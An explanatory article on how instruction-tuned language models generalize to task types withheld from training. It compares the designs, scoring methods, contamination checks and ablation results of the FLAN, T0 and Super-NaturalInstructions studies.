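# Generalization of instruction-tuned language models to task types withheld from training

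## Instruction tuning and what counts as an unseen task

Instruction tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers take a model that has learned only to predict text and train it further on many tasks, each given as a written instruction with the desired output. The model then does better on those tasks, and it can also do better on tasks that the developers left out of the extra training. Three projects, FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions, first tested this second effect on a large scale in 2021 and 2022. Researchers disagree about what causes it. The model may be working toward the goal stated in a new instruction, or it may be reusing a procedure that it learned on a similar task.

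### From predicting text to following instructions

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A well-known example is GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020). Its 175 billion adjustable parameters were all set by training it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in web pages, books and Wikipedia. Such a model produces plausible continuations. Given "Translate this sentence into French" and a sentence, it may write the translation or another exercise, as if continuing a worksheet, since real text goes on in both ways. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) write in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* that this training gives a model broad knowledge but does not guarantee that it will follow a request.

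Instruction tuning changes the training data more than the training method. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, write out a typical objective. Each example *i* has a source text *sᵢ* (the instruction and the input) and a target text *tᵢ* (the desired output), and training adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss

L(θ) = − Σᵢ Σⱼ log p_θ(tᵢⱼ | sᵢ, tᵢ,<ⱼ)

where *tᵢⱼ* is the *j*-th token of the output and *tᵢ,<ⱼ* stands for the output tokens before it. The model pays a penalty for every output token to which it gave a low probability, and nothing for the tokens of the instruction. Suppose one model reaches the right output by working out what the instruction asks, and another by spotting a familiar pattern in the input. If they give that output the same probability, their loss is the same. So a low training loss cannot show which of the two a developer has got.

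Most of the early training examples came from existing research datasets. Researchers turn a raw data item into an instruction by writing a prompt wording, a text pattern with slots for the item. For example, natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), the T0 paper, gives the NLI pattern "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?" Its label set, the answers the task allows, is yes, maybe and no.

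One dataset usually has several instruction wordings. For FLAN, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, wrote ten for each of 62 datasets and took at most 30,000 items from each dataset. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates the total at about a million pairs of instruction and response. Iyer and colleagues show how much wordings can differ by printing one cause-and-effect item as it appears in four collections. In one, a long definition precedes the item and the right answer is "1", while in another there is no instruction and the right answer is a whole sentence. Some wordings reverse the task, asking for a movie review where the dataset asked for the sentiment of one. Iyer and colleagues removed such wordings because they introduce one kind of task under the name of another.

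The two main forms of testing are zero-shot, where the prompt contains an instruction but no solved examples, and few-shot, where it also contains some (typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3). The model's parameters stay fixed in both. *The Prompt Report* (2024) reprints an illustration from Brown and colleagues in which the zero-shot prompt is "Translate English to French" and the word "cheese", and the few-shot prompt adds pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer". A model could infer the task from those pairs even if it ignored the instruction, so zero-shot testing better isolates the effect of instructions. But "zero-shot" means only that the prompt has no solved examples, and the model may still have trained extensively on the task.

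### When is a task unseen?

Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, set the problem up formally. Each task *t* has an instruction *I_t* and a set of pairs (*x*, *y*) of input and correct output. In ordinary supervised learning a model learns M(*x*) = *y* for one task, and the test uses fresh pairs from that same task. In the cross-task version the model trains on a set of seen tasks and must then produce

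M(*I_t*, *x*) = *y*, for *t* in T_unseen, where T_seen ∩ T_unseen = ∅.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) keeps this definition and stresses that at test time the instruction is the model's only source of information about the task. By default, its *I_t* contains a task definition and two solved examples, so in the vocabulary above it is a few-shot prompt. *The Right Time Matters* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds that, to count as a success, the output must score above some threshold on a chosen metric, so whether a model "generalizes" depends partly on the metric and the threshold.

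The formula doesn't specify when two tasks are different, and researchers use the word "task" in very different ways. Iyer and colleagues use "task" and "dataset" interchangeably. Mishra and colleagues define tasks much more narrowly and get six from a single question-answering dataset, including writing a question, answering it, and writing a wrong answer to it. Sanh and colleagues define a task as a general ability that a group of datasets tests. Under the narrowest of these definitions, a model could succeed on an "unseen task" after training on five closely related tasks.

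The most important unit for this question is the task type, a group of datasets that require the same kind of judgement or output, such as translation. A task type is withheld if all its datasets are left out of the instruction-tuning data and kept for testing. Wei and colleagues, who call task types "clusters", count a dataset as unseen only if the model trained on no dataset from any cluster to which it belongs, so testing *c* clusters takes *c* separately tuned models. They also drop paraphrase detection from training when they test natural language inference (NLI), because they consider judging whether two sentences mean the same thing too similar to judging whether one follows from the other.

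That last precaution implies that two officially distinct task types can be too similar, so the borders between types do not guarantee distance. Sanh and colleagues call the categories fuzzy and sort datasets by format rather than by the skill they require, while Wang and colleagues define a type by the nature of the mapping from input to output. He and colleagues object to the whole scheme because people drew up the categories, while a model receives only tokens. In their view, the similarity that matters is between individual items, and items of different types may be similar.

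### Four kinds of novelty

An item, a wording, a dataset or a task type can be new at test time, and some of these require more generalization than others. A model can handle a new item from a familiar dataset in a familiar wording by using a procedure fitted to that dataset, including its quirks. A new wording removes the cue that triggered the procedure, so the model has to connect unfamiliar words to something it can already do. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) isolate this step in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* by having graduate students write new instructions for a task, equivalent in meaning to those from training.

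A new dataset of a familiar task type uses different texts and often different labelling conventions, so tricks that worked only on the old dataset stop working. The model has still practised the kind of judgement the task requires. When a whole task type is withheld, the items and dataset are new and the model has not practised that judgement either, at least not under that name. Mishra and colleagues compare leaving out one task, one dataset and one whole category, and observe that leaving out a category makes the test tasks less similar to the training tasks.

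The order is a rule of thumb, since a bizarre wording of a practised task could well be harder than a plain wording of a withheld type that resembles something in training. Test material can also leak into the training set. Tasks of different types may draw on the same source texts, so Wang and colleagues remove every training task that shares a source dataset with a test task. Iyer and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 tokens and inspected by hand the about 14,000 pairs of training and test tasks in which more than 1% of the test examples overlapped. Neither check covers the base model's own training data, which may have included the withheld type in some form. For example, Sanh and colleagues mention websites that list trivia questions with their answers, which are in effect training data for question answering.

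### Three ways to score an answer

Where a task has a label set *C*, researchers often skip the model's written output and rank the allowed answers by probability:

ŷ = argmax over *c* in *C* of log p_θ(*c* | *I_t*, *x*).

The label with the highest probability counts as the model's answer. This puts long labels at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the label's probability by a number below one. Brown and colleagues usually correct for length, but Sanh and colleagues do not. Wei and colleagues note that a model that favors "yes" may also spread probability over synonyms such as "true" and "correct", so that "yes" can lose to "no". To address this, they list the options at the end of the prompt. Ranking also guarantees an allowed answer, even from a model that would otherwise have written gibberish, and random guessing among three labels scores one third.

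Exact match is stricter. The model generates free text, which counts as correct only if it is identical to the reference, so "entailment" scores zero where the reference is "yes". A rise in exact match may therefore reflect better judgement, or only that the model has learned the expected wording.

For longer outputs the usual measure is ROUGE-L, which Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004) for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, gaps allowed, in both the reference (length *m*) and the output (length *n*). Dividing the length of that sequence by *m* gives recall *R*, and dividing it by *n* gives precision *P*. The score combines them:

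F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P),

with β setting the weight of recall. Take the reference "police killed the gunman" and β = 1. The output "police kill the gunman" shares three words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" shares two and scores 0.5, which is half credit for getting the event backwards. When both texts are a single word, ROUGE-L reduces to exact match. An output of "yes it is" against the reference "yes" scores 0.5 (*R* is 1, *P* is one third), so a change in verbosity alone can move the number.

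### The stated-aim and nearby-task accounts

According to the stated-aim account, an instruction-tuned model works out what an instruction asks for and does that, even when no training task resembles it. Wei and colleagues started from the hope that a model taught to perform tasks described in instructions would learn to follow instructions in general. *Multitask Prompted Training* calls this account the leading hypothesis for why prompts succeed, notes the challenges to it, and takes no side. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) still holds this view, attributing success on unseen tasks to a competence like "simply understanding the instruction" and treating instruction tuning as a machine counterpart of the human ability to take on a task when told about it.

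(The quotation above is loose: the paper's exact words are "simply by understanding the instruction".)

According to the nearby-task account, the model answers an unseen instruction with a procedure it learned on a similar task. He and colleagues defend a version for single items, in which success on a test item depends on how closely some training items resemble it. The account needs a measure of resemblance fixed in advance. Without one, a defender can always find a training task that looks close enough after the fact, so no success could count against the account.

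*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) raises a possibility more deflationary than either account, that tuning may teach a model little beyond the form of the answer, and the model then guesses within that form. Other positions lie between the two accounts. The instruction might pick out a skill that the model already has. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) draws a related distinction for solved examples in a prompt, between recognizing a known task and learning a new mapping from inputs to labels. Less deflationary still, a model might combine familiar operations in a way it never practised, which requires sensitivity to the instruction but still depends on having learned those operations.

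### One item under three instructions

In natural language inference (NLI), a model might be given the premise "Maria sold her bicycle to a neighbour on Friday" and the hypothesis "A neighbour bought a bicycle". The correct label is yes. The model's instruction tuning might have included no NLI, but many yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Instruction | Stated-aim account predicts | Nearby-task account predicts |
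|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: "If the premise is true, is the hypothesis true? Answer yes, maybe or no." | yes | yes |
| Reworded: "Does accepting the first sentence commit a reader to the second (yes), to its denial (no), or to neither (maybe)?" | yes | yes if the prompt still resembles a practised task; otherwise the answer may change |
| Conflicting: "Answer yes, maybe or no, but choose a label that is wrong for this pair." | maybe or no | yes |

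The ordinary instruction cannot show whether a model understands NLI or is using the passage-question procedure, because both lead to the same answer. The procedure treats the premise as the passage and the hypothesis as the question, and replies yes. Over a whole dataset, items whose correct label is "maybe" might help a little to distinguish the two, since a yes-or-no procedure never produces that answer. But a model that understood the aim might also get those items wrong if it had rarely used "maybe" as an answer.

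Rewording the instruction is a harder test of the nearby-task account, but it gives only weak evidence. The stated-aim account predicts that the answer will stay the same, but two sentences followed by a label set may be enough to trigger the old procedure however the instruction is phrased. A changed answer is consistent with the nearby-task account, but also with a model that tries to follow instructions and misreads an awkward one.

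The predictions differ only when the instruction asks for something other than the usual answer to a familiar input. Farajidizaji and Raina keep the input fixed and change the instruction, so a difference in the response reflects the instruction. The model must first show that it can answer the ordinary version, because otherwise a wrong label may mean only that it cannot do the task. A model that guesses at random among three labels will also give a wrong one two times in three, and so will appear to follow the instruction most of the time.

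Even if a model reliably answered "maybe" or "no", this would not fully establish the stated-aim account, because the model could be combining two practised operations, finding the right label and then choosing another. The training data may also already contain the supposedly novel request. In the collection that Mishra and colleagues assembled, eight of the 61 tasks belong to a category that asks for incorrect answers. For a model tuned on those tasks, deliberately giving a wrong label is similar to what it was trained to do.

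## Three experiments that withheld whole task types

By April 2021, Mishra and colleagues had some evidence that instruction tuning carries over to new tasks, but their model had only 140 million parameters and their collection only 61 tasks. Three larger studies followed within a year: FLAN in September 2021, T0 in October and Super-NaturalInstructions in April 2022 (dates from Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023, *The Flan Collection*). All three kept entire task types out of the tuning data, but their designs differ so much that "works on unseen tasks" means something different in each.

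### FLAN: a separate model for each test

Wei and colleagues, at Google, started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. It had been trained to predict text on 2.49 trillion tokens of web pages, computer code, dialogue and Wikipedia, about 90% of it English. They sorted their 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. They tuned a separate copy of LaMDA-PT for each cluster they tested, so FLAN refers to a training method rather than a single model. Tuning took less than 2% as many steps as the original training.

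Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3, a larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten datasets it also beat GPT-3 with solved examples in the prompt. These counts depend on how the instruction wordings are scored. Each dataset had up to ten wordings, and Wei and colleagues report both the mean score over all of them and the score of the wording that did best on development data (labelled items set aside for such choices). The count of 20 uses the second method. This is arguably fair to GPT-3, since its developers had engineered their prompts too, but it means that Wei and colleagues used labelled items of the withheld type to choose the instruction, though not to train the model.

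The choice of wording matters a lot on some datasets. On CB, an NLI dataset, FLAN averages 64.1% across wordings and scores 83.9% with the selected one. CB's validation set has 56 items, so the 20-point difference is about eleven answers.

GPT-3 also differs from FLAN in its training text, so outperforming GPT-3 is weak evidence about the effect of the tuning. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT, the untuned model, is more informative. On OpenbookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the mean score rose from 41.8% to 77.4%. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, it rose from 51.0%, about chance, to 92.6%. French-to-English translation rose from 7.2 to 35.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, but the untuned model reached 34.7 with five solved examples in its prompt.

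Even this comparison changes both the tuning and the prompts. Wei and colleagues considered LaMDA-PT unsuited to natural instructions before tuning, so they gave it the prompts that Brown and colleagues had written for GPT-3, without adapting them. FLAN received instructions. Some of the difference could therefore come from the prompts, and the study can't show how much.

The gains did not extend to every task type. FLAN improved on its base model in only three of seven commonsense and coreference tasks. (In a coreference task, the model decides which person or thing a word such as "she" refers to.) Reading comprehension results were also mixed. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, LaMDA-PT scored 81.0% and FLAN averaged 80.2%. On ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a news passage, FLAN averaged 67.8% and GPT-3 scored 90.2%.

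Wei and colleagues attribute the commonsense and coreference results to the form of the tasks. In these tasks, the model finishes a sentence or paragraph, as it did throughout its original training, so an instruction adds almost nothing. This explanation is plausible, and it narrows the claim to say that instruction tuning helped when a model needed to be told what to do but did not make it better at judging how a passage continues.

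### T0: four types withheld at once

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* comes from BigScience, an open research project with participants from more than 250 institutions. Its model, T0, has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as FLAN. T0 was fine-tuned from T5+LM, a version of T5 that was first trained to fill in deleted stretches of text and then trained on another 100 billion tokens to predict the next word.

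Sanh and colleagues withheld four task types from a single model, T0: NLI, coreference resolution, sentence completion and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They chose NLI partly because most people find it intuitive to label pairs of sentences as entailment or contradiction, though few have practised it. They trained T0 on 39 datasets of the remaining types, with about eight wordings each. To make the comparison with GPT-3 fair, they also excluded every dataset on which GPT-3 had been evaluated.

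Sanh and colleagues were stricter than Wei and colleagues about prompt wording. They did not use results on the test tasks to choose wordings, and they report the median and spread of scores across all wordings. They also chose which saved version of the model to use based only on its scores on the training tasks. They gave T5+LM, the model from which T0 was trained, the same prompts as T0. Of the three studies, theirs has the cleanest before-and-after comparison.

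The table compares T0 with FLAN on seven datasets that both studies used. All figures are zero-shot accuracy in percent. The figures for FLAN are means across prompt wordings, while those for T0 and T5+LM are medians.

| Dataset | Type | Chance | LaMDA-PT | FLAN | T5+LM | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | NLI | 50.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 51.8 | 81.2 |
| CB | NLI | 33.3 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
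| ANLI, round 3 | NLI | 33.3 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 33.8 | 42.4 |
| COPA | choosing a cause or effect | 50.0 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 55.0 | 90.8 |
| StoryCloze | choosing a story's ending | 50.0 | 79.5 | 92.2 | 48.9 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag | choosing a continuation | 25.0 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| Winogrande | coreference | 50.0 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 50.7 | 60.5 |

Before tuning, LaMDA-PT already scored 90% on COPA, while T5+LM was close to chance there and on nearly everything else. After tuning, both scored just under 91% on COPA, a gain of less than one point for LaMDA-PT and 36 points for T5+LM. When a base model starts at chance, part of its gain may come from learning to respond to such prompts at all.

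The NLI rows are the most interesting, since both studies withheld NLI and both models improved on it. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the dataset. T0's RTE score alone would suggest that it had more or less learned NLI from other tasks, but it is only nine points above chance on the third round of ANLI, a dataset of items that people wrote to fool language models.

T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 withheld datasets, all except Winogrande and HellaSwag. Brown and colleagues had published GPT-3's score for only one prompt wording per dataset, so Sanh and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with the ten wordings they had used for T0. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the same wording as the published result, below the published 63.5%, and its median score with the other nine was 52.96%, which is close to guessing. On RTE, at least, T0's lead over GPT-3 would have been larger if the comparison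 had used the same set of wordings for both models.

A twelfth dataset, LAMBADA, would have counted against T0. It tests whether a model can predict the next word of a passage. On the standard version, T0 got 18.7% right, while a version of GPT-3 of about the same size got 72.5%. T0 reached 40.5% when Sanh and colleagues switched to GPT-3's prompt and its variant of the data. They left LAMBADA out of the evaluation because it requires an open-ended answer, unlike the other completion tasks, and because GPT-3 had trained on a large part of the test passages. Both reasons are reasonable, but T0's poor performance on LAMBADA still fits the pattern in FLAN's results, where tuning helped least on tasks that amount to continuing a text.

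#### Results on BIG-bench

For a broader test, Sanh and colleagues ran T0 on 14 English tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers contributed to so that language models could be tested on unfamiliar problems. Each task used the one prompt that BIG-bench's maintainers had supplied. At least one version of T0 beat all the maintainers' baseline models on all but one of the 14 tasks, StrategyQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning.

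T0 also beat T5+LM on all 14, but by very uneven margins. It scored 55.4% to T5+LM's 31.0% on working out the order of a row of objects, but only 51.8% to 50.0% on judging syllogisms and 52.5% to 51.6% on telling true statements from common misconceptions. Some of the test sets are tiny. On Novel Concepts, which has 32 questions, T0's 15.62% is five right answers and T5+LM's 9.38% is three.

A flat score on syllogisms doesn't show that T0 failed to identify the task, because a model can identify a task and still lack the logic to complete it. The large gains are also harder to interpret than they look, because Sanh and colleagues did not measure how much BIG-bench overlaps with their training tasks. They argue that much overlap is unlikely, since the benchmark's contributors set out to test novel skills.

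#### HellaSwag without its instruction

HellaSwag gives the start of a passage and four possible continuations. With instructions, T0's median score was 33.65%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are redundant for such tasks, so Sanh and colleagues removed them and left an unfinished passage for the model to continue. T0 then scored 57.93%, about the same as FLAN. The same change made little difference on Winogrande, where T0 scored 62.15% without instructions and a median of 60.46% with them.

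So T0 could pick the right continuation much more often than its official score suggests, and it scored 24 points lower with a correct instruction than without one. The stated-aim account has trouble explaining this. If a model works out what task an instruction describes and then does it, an accurate but redundant instruction should do no harm. But removing the instruction also made the prompt more like ordinary text, which is what a language model is trained on most, and the experiment can't show which of the two changes raised the score.

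Two further versions of T0 trained on more datasets, so some of their scores don't measure generalization to withheld tasks. T0+ adds GPT-3's evaluation datasets to the training, and T0++ adds most of SuperGLUE, a standard set of language tests. T0+ scores 85.8% on HellaSwag, for example, but that dataset was part of its training. For T0++, only NLI and the BIG-bench tasks still count as withheld.

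### Super-NaturalInstructions: 119 test tasks with solved examples

Wang and colleagues used a larger collection, Super-NaturalInstructions, for which 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages through an open call. Its instructions average 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 in FLAN, and are meant to define each task fully, so that an ordinary reader could do it from the definition. For RTE, the definition explains what it means for one sentence to entail another and tells the reader to answer "1" if the first entails the second and "0" otherwise.

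Wang and colleagues picked 12 task types for testing, including textual entailment (their name for NLI), word analogies, grammar correction and title writing. These types contain 154 tasks, 119 of them in English. After dropping every training task that shared a source dataset with a test task, they had 757 English tasks left for training. They tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on these to produce Tk-Instruct. A multilingual version, mTk-Instruct, has 13 billion parameters.

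All models had to write out their answers, and the score is ROUGE-L.

| Method | English (119 tasks) | Other languages (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Copying the output of a solved example | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5, untuned (11 billion parameters) | 30.2 | – |
| T0 (11 billion) | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) | 52.1 | 52.8 |
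| mTk-Instruct (13 billion) | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11 billion) | 62.0 | – |
| Supervised training on the test tasks | 74.3 | 94.0 |

The last row is an estimate of the ceiling from models trained on 1,000 labelled items from each test task. The floor is the score from copying the output of one of the solved examples. Copying takes no understanding, but it scores 28.5 in English because it is as good as guessing on tasks with a label set. Tk-Instruct covers 73% of the distance between that floor and the ceiling, InstructGPT 52%, T0 8% and untuned T5 4%. mTk-Instruct scores 66.1 in the other languages, higher than Tk-Instruct's 62.0 in English, but it covers only 36% of the distance because copying scores 50.3 in those languages.

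The main difference from the other two studies is that this was not a zero-shot test, because the default prompt included two of the solved examples mentioned in the table. Wang and colleagues also trained and tested a 3-billion-parameter version with the definition alone, and it scored 45.0, compared with 54.3 with both the definition and the examples. The score of 62.0 therefore shows that Tk-Instruct could take on new tasks from a description and a demonstration together, but it overstates what the description achieved by itself.

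Tk-Instruct's ten-point lead over InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned with human ratings of its answers, is also less straightforward than it seems. Tk-Instruct was trained on hundreds of other tasks laid out exactly like the test tasks, which presumably helped. Wang and colleagues suspect that T0 did poorly because their style of instruction was too unlike the one it was trained on, which also suggests that familiarity with the format matters. InstructGPT's training data are not public and could have included some of the test tasks, which would have favoured it. To save money, Wang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on only 20 items per task, compared with up to 100 for the other models.

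Tk-Instruct and the untuned T5 in the table don't share the same starting model. The untuned model is T5 with extra next-word training, because the original T5 cannot continue a text well. Tk-Instruct was trained from the original T5, which gave better results as a starting point. The rise from 30.2 to 62.0 is therefore not quite a before-and-after measurement, though the choice of starting model is unlikely to explain much of such a large gap.

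ROUGE-L is reasonably reliable as an overall score. Crowdworkers compared outputs with the reference answers on ten items from each of 60 tasks, and they rated Tk-Instruct's output at least as good as the reference 77% of the time. Their ratings ranked the models in nearly the same order as ROUGE-L did. On individual tasks, however, ROUGE-L can be misleading. In grammar correction, for example, most words of the input are already right, so a model that returns the sentence unchanged gets a high score.

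### How strictly each study defined "unseen"

| | FLAN | T0 | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task types in the scheme | 12 | 12 | 76 |
| Withheld from the tested model | the tested type, plus close relatives in some cases | four types | 12 types, plus tasks from the same source datasets |
| Prompt at test time | instruction | instruction | definition and two solved examples |
| Treatment of wordings | mean, or best on development data | median | one definition per task |
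| Scoring | ranking of labels; free text for tasks such as translation | ranking of answers | word overlap in free text |
| Prompts for the base model | those written for GPT-3 | the same as T0's | the same as Tk-Instruct's |

None of the three experiments is the strictest in every respect. T0's training excluded a third of its task types, including NLI, coreference and sentence completion. The FLAN model tested on NLI was trained on coreference and sentence completion, but not on paraphrase detection, which T0's training included. Wang and colleagues withheld the most types but defined them much more narrowly. For example, they withheld the task of deciding whether a passage contains the answer to a question, but kept question answering in the training. In a scheme with 12 broad types, the two might well have counted as one.

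Wang and colleagues were the most careful about shared sources, but their 119 English test tasks are less varied than they appear, because all eight word-analogy tasks come from one dataset and three of the entailment tasks come from ANLI.

A model could also have seen test items before instruction tuning, so two of the studies searched the base model's original training text for pieces of them. Wei and colleagues found overlaps in nearly every item of the first two rounds of ANLI. Over 97% of these overlaps affected only the background passage and not the hypothesis that the model has to judge, so the model could not have memorized the answers. Across all the datasets they checked, removing the overlapping items did not tend to lower scores. Sanh and colleagues found matches for 5.2% of RTE's hypotheses, mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", and for 9% of HellaSwag's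 items. Such searches find only copied text, so they would miss a web page that teaches the same kind of judgement with different sentences.

The scores also measure different things. T0 used ranking, which measures judgement well but is a poor measure of whether a model would follow instructions if it had to write its own reply. Tk-Instruct had to write its replies, so part of its gain over an untuned model could come from learning the expected form of an answer. The same could be true of FLAN's translation scores.

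The three studies established that tuning on some task types can raise scores on withheld types, in models of quite different size and origin. The gain was large for some withheld types and absent for others. Because the studies used only ordinary instructions, their results can't distinguish between the stated-aim and nearby-task accounts.

### What became of the models and datasets

Researchers soon merged the three collections, and task types that had once been withheld became training data. In December 2022 Iyer and colleagues at Meta combined them with five other collections into a pool of 1,991 tasks. The collections overlapped heavily, and SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset, appeared in almost all of them. Iyer and colleagues built three tests from the pool. The strictest used entirely withheld categories, and the two easier ones used new tasks in familiar categories and new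 items from familiar tasks.

Google's successor to FLAN, the Flan 2022 collection of Longpre and colleagues, did not withhold whole task types. It combines the original FLAN data with Super-NaturalInstructions, an enlarged version of T0's training set, and some reasoning, dialogue and programming data, for 1,836 tasks in all. NLI, the main example of a withheld type in 2021, is now counted among the training tasks. The withheld tests are MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult BIG-bench tasks. MMLU is a new dataset of a familiar type, since T0's training set alone contained several datasets of multiple-choice questions.

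Longpre and colleagues also compared the collections directly by tuning the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on each in turn. On zero-shot MMLU, the model scored 41.4% with the original FLAN data, 46.1% with the enlarged T0 data and 35.6% with Super-NaturalInstructions. On zero-shot BIG-Bench Hard, the scores were 28.1%, 26.0% and 10.4%, respectively. Super-NaturalInstructions also came last on both benchmarks when the prompts included solved examples. Yet Tk-Instruct had easily beaten T0 on the test that Wang and colleagues built. How well a collection prepares a model for unseen tasks evidently depends on the tasks chosen, and each collection did well on tests that its own makers had designed.

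These collections are now dated as training sets for chatbots. *It's All in The [MASK]* (2025) reports that 120 million of the 396 million examples in the Flan 2022 collection have single-token answers. It contrasts the collection with newer sets such as Tülu 3, which train models to give the longer replies people expect of an assistant.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes another use of the FLAN data, earlier in training. OLMo 2 is an open language model, and its developers pretrained it first on mostly web text, then added FLAN data to the pool for a second phase of pretraining. The pool contains 17 billion tokens of FLAN data, after the removal of overlaps with test data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for finding out whether a given text was in a model's training data, places this "mid-training" between pretraining and the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. A model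 mid-trained on FLAN data may look like a base model, but it has already been trained on translation, NLI and the other FLAN task types, phrased as instructions. Anyone repeating the 2021 experiments on such a model would have to withhold the task type from mid-training as well.

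## What raised scores on withheld tasks

FLAN, T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions also report ablations, experiments in which the model is tuned again with one factor changed. These varied the number of tasks, the size of the model and the form of the instructions. They are better evidence about causes than the main scores, although in several of them a second factor changed along with the first.

### Number of tasks and number of items

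In one FLAN experiment, Wei and colleagues withheld three clusters: NLI, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering factual questions without a passage to consult). They tuned on one of the remaining clusters, then added more one at a time until they reached seven, starting with the clusters that had the most datasets. The average score on the withheld clusters rose with almost every addition and had not levelled off at seven. Sentiment analysis added very little, but they tried only one order, so it might have helped more if it had come first.

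Adding a cluster also adds datasets, so Wei and colleagues ran a second comparison that kept all seven training clusters and varied the number of datasets in each. Tuning on up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average score on the withheld clusters by almost 10%.

Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with random samples of up to 757 training tasks and a 3-billion-parameter T5. The score on withheld types grew log-linearly, roughly as

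score ≈ a + b log N,

where *N* is the number of training tasks. Each doubling of *N* adds about the same number of points, so going from 64 tasks to 128 brings about as much as going from 378 to 756. Extra tasks can also partly replace extra parameters. T5-large, about a quarter of the size, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 after training on 128.

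The number of items per task mattered much less. Scores stopped improving at 64 items per task, although supervised learning on a single task usually benefits from many more. This plateau would be unexpected if the gain on withheld tasks came from continued improvement at each training task. But it is consistent with the nearby-task account if a pretrained model can learn a procedure from 64 items, which may be the case. The rise in scores with the number of tasks doesn't distinguish between the accounts either, because more tasks give a model more practice at reading instructions and also make it more likely that one of the tasks resembles the test.

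The T0 results show how hard it is to vary only the number of training datasets. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the median score on all five NLI datasets rose when training went from 39 datasets to 49 (T0+), and again at 55 (T0++). However, Sanh and colleagues had withheld sentence completion from the original T0's training because it was possibly too similar to NLI. T0+'s training included HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, so some of its improvement on NLI could come from training on a similar task type rather than from the larger number of datasets.

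### Model size

FLAN and T0 gave opposite results for small models. Wei and colleagues tuned versions of their base model with 422 million, 2 billion, 8 billion, 68 billion and 137 billion parameters. Tuning substantially raised scores on withheld clusters for the two largest and lowered them for the other three. They suggest that learning about 40 training tasks used up all the capacity of the small models, while the large ones had capacity left to learn to follow instructions. But Sanh and colleagues found that tuning improved even a 3-billion-parameter version of T0.

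Sanh and colleagues propose two reasons for the difference but did not test either. The first is T0's base model, T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a separate decoder that writes the output. T5 was originally trained to fill in deleted text, which has often worked better than training on next-word prediction alone. The second is the variety of T0's prompts. In one, for example, an administrator of the question-and-answer site Quora asks whether two posts can be merged, which is an indirect way of asking whether one paraphrases the other.

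A third possibility is that the comparisons started from different baselines. The untuned T5+LM was close to chance on T0's prompts, so almost any adaptation to those prompts would have helped. If Wei and colleagues tested their small untuned models with GPT-3's prompts, as they did with the large one, tuning had to improve on a stronger baseline.

Later results count against FLAN's capacity explanation, at least as a general rule. Longpre and colleagues tuned five sizes of T5 on between 8 and 1,836 tasks. On the withheld MMLU benchmark, only the smallest model peaked before 1,836 tasks. T5-Base, which has well under a billion parameters, was still improving at that point, although by FLAN's explanation 40 tasks should have filled its capacity. Scores on tasks used in training did show some sign of a limit. They peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though less in the larger models.

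### Instructions in the training data

Wei and colleagues also tested whether instructions mattered, since practice on many tasks might be enough to raise scores. They tuned one model on bare inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. They tuned another with a label before each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]", where WMT'14 is the dataset. The table gives the scores on four withheld clusters.

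| Training prompts | Test prompts | NLI | Reading comprehension | Closed-book QA | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| instructions | instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| no instructions | instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| dataset names | instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| dataset names | dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

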